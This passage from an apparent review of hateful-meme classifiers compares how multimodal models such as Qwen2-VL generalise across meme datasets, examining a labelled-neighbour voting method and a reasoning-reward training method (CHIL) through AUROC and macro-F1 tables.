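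Mei and colleagues' results rule this out as the main explanation, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold and it didn't improve. After training on Hateful Memes, the larger Qwen2-VL's accuracy on MAMI rose from 58.5% to 61.9%, about a quarter of the gain from training on MAMI itself, but its AUROC fell by five points. The model's threshold improved even though it ranked memes less accurately, so a paper that reported only accuracy could have presented this as successful transfer.

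The threshold could still explain part of the results in Aggarwal et al. and Saha et al., because both report macro-F1, which depends on the threshold. ProCap's score of 34.9 on Harm-P is close to the 33 or 34 that a classifier gets by giving every meme the same answer. ProCap may still rank those memes slightly better than chance, but macro-F1 would hardly show it.

### Reading the caption without the picture

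Models may also never learn to combine the picture with the caption. They might do well enough on familiar memes by using only the captions, then fail on new ones, where different words matter.

Aggarwal and colleagues estimated how much each word and image patch contributed to a classifier's prediction using Shapley values, which measure how the prediction changes when parts of the input are present or absent. Text accounted for 83% of the total. They also trained BERT, a text-only model, on about 107,000 posts from nine hate speech datasets that contained no memes. Tested on meme captions alone, BERT had a macro-F1 of 48 on HarMeme, 53 on MAMI and 52 on Hateful Memes. The best of the three meme classifiers scored 57, 60 and 53 after training on a meme dataset other than the one used for testing.

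The paper's conclusion that only the text helps these classifiers generalise is hard to draw from scores so close to chance, since neither the text classifier nor the meme classifiers generalised much. The results do show that access to the picture gave the meme classifiers very little advantage on unfamiliar datasets.

If failure to combine picture and caption were the main cause, MuPHI should be an especially good training set, because all of its harm comes from the combination. In Saha and colleagues' table, it is the best outside training set for Qwen2.5-VL on Harm-C, but only the second best of three on Hateful Memes and Harm-P. This isn't a decisive test, because a model might find a shortcut in MuPHI too. Its harmless captions are short positive phrases, so a model could learn to recognise their cheerful tone and ignore the picture.

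Different definitions and recurring topics are the best supported of the four explanations, and they probably work together. Both suggest that a model needs some information about the new dataset, which the next method provides.

### Letting labelled neighbours vote

RA-HMD includes a way to judge unfamiliar memes without retraining. Mei and colleagues called the method LMM-RGCL in an earlier version of their paper and published the final version at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2025. RA-HMD first trains an LMM together with a small added classifier. A contrastive stage then moves memes with the same label closer together than memes with opposite labels.

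The neighbour vote uses these distances directly. For a new meme, a program searches a collection of labelled memes for the K most similar ones, with K usually set to 20. Each hateful neighbour counts as +1 and each harmless one as −1, multiplied by its similarity to the new meme:

p(hateful) = σ(y₁s₁ + y₂s₂ + … + y_K s_K)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a meme has three hateful neighbours, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two harmless ones, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6. The total is 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the verdict is "hateful".

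The table compares AUROC scores for three ways of getting a verdict from the same trained Qwen2-VL (7B). As before, "other" means Hateful Memes for HarMeme, and vice versa.

| How the model gives its verdict | HarMeme, trained on same | HarMeme, trained on other | Hateful Memes, trained on same | Hateful Memes, trained on other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In words | 92.8 | 64.5 | 90.2 | 74.2 |
| Through the trained classifier | 93.2 | 57.9 | 91.1 | 59.5 |
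| Through the neighbour vote | 93.2 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 77.1 |

On familiar memes the choice makes almost no difference. On HarMeme after training on Hateful Memes, the classifier scores 57.9 and the vote 88.8.

However, the vote takes its labelled neighbours from the training set of the dataset it is being tested on. For HarMeme, that set contains 3,013 memes labelled by HarMeme's own annotators. The trained classifier in the row above was given none of these labels. Mei and colleagues also report that the vote beats few-shot prompting of an ordinarily fine-tuned model by 21.6 points on HarMeme, but the prompt contained only four labelled memes.

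How much of the improvement comes from the labels, and how much from training on the other dataset? Mei and colleagues provide what is needed to separate the two, because they also ran the vote on models without RA-HMD training:

| Qwen2-VL (7B) | HarMeme, in words | HarMeme, vote | Hateful Memes, in words | Hateful Memes, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.8 | 80.1 | 71.9 | 74.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the other dataset | 63.0 | 84.5 | 71.1 | 75.8 |
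| RA-HMD on the other dataset | 64.5 | 88.8 | 74.2 | 77.1 |

The vote reaches 80.1 on HarMeme with a model that has had no meme training. The final score of 88.8 is 24 points higher than the untrained model scores when it answers in words, and about 15 of those points come from searching HarMeme's labels.

The other nine come from training on Hateful Memes. Even ordinary fine-tuning raised the vote's score by 4.4 points, although it slightly lowered the score for answers in words. The training had apparently improved the model's ability to recognize which memes are alike. Part of the gain therefore did transfer, but the usual test, which asks the model to say whether a meme is harmful, didn't detect it.

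The share-of-gain formula can also be applied to votes. On HarMeme, the untrained model's vote scores 80.1. Training on HarMeme raises this to 93.2, and training on Hateful Memes raises it to 88.8, which is 66% of the gain (8.7 / 13.1). In the other direction, training on HarMeme achieves only 16% of the gain on Hateful Memes (2.6 / 16.3). Hateful Memes has nearly three times as many training memes and covers more subjects, which may be why training on it transfers better.

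The contrastive stage added about twice as many points on out-of-domain memes as on in-domain ones. It raised the vote's score by 2.5 points on HarMeme and 2.7 on Hateful Memes.

The vote's value depends on how many labelled memes a platform has. With 3,000 of them, ordinary fine-tuning on HarMeme gives a slightly higher AUROC (91.8) than the vote and takes few resources. The vote's advantage is that moderators can add today's memes to the collection and use them immediately. With fewer labels, the benefit may disappear. On MultiOFF, which has 445 labelled memes to search, the vote's accuracy was 63.8% against the untrained model's 63.4%, a difference of less than one meme. On Harm-P, the vote reached 64.5%, compared with 55.5% for the untrained model and 85.9% for ordinary in-domain fine-tuning.

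### Does better reasoning transfer?

Saha and colleagues tried to improve transfer without labels from the new dataset. Their method, CHIL, rewards a model both for the right verdict and for explaining how the picture and caption combine. They hoped that sound reasoning would make the model depend less on patterns specific to one dataset.

CHIL beat ordinary training on labels in 29 of 36 cross-dataset tests (81%), with a reported average gain of 2.5 points of macro-F1. For these tests, each of three models was trained on one of four datasets at a time and tested on the other three.

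That average covers only the 27 tests in which the models trained on MuPHI, Harm-C or Harm-P, and CHIL improved the scores on all 27. It leaves out the nine cross-dataset tests in which the models trained on Hateful Memes. CHIL lowered seven of those nine scores, and the average change across the nine was a drop of about five points. Across all 36 tests, the average gain is only about 0.7 points.

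Hateful Memes is also where CHIL had its largest in-domain gains. Its effect on Qwen2.5-VL shows how far the two can come apart:

| Qwen2.5-VL (7B), trained on Hateful Memes | Labels only | CHIL |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on Hateful Memes | 60.4 | 78.5 |
| Tested on MuPHI | 66.5 | 49.6 |
| Tested on Harm-C | 44.6 | 39.3 |
| Tested on Harm-P | 54.4 | 47.4 |

The model gained 18 points on the benchmark it trained on and lost an average of almost ten on the other three. Saha and colleagues suggest that Hateful Memes has inconsistent labels and that CHIL amplified whatever the model learned from them. This is possible, but they didn't test it by training on a cleaned version of the dataset. Reinforcement learning may also have fitted the model more closely to the dataset.

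The 27 improvements are small but still encouraging. They come from only nine trained models, each tested three times, so they aren't independent, although Saha and colleagues treat them as independent in their significance test. The comparison models also had no reinforcement learning, so the gains could come from that extra training rather than from grading the explanations.

Smaller choices also affect the scores. Saha and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL, trained on Hateful Memes labels and tested on Harm-C, scored 58.6 in the table based on single-word verdicts and 44.6 in the comparison with CHIL. The two scores come from the same kind of training, yet they differ by 14 points, more than five times CHIL's reported average gain.
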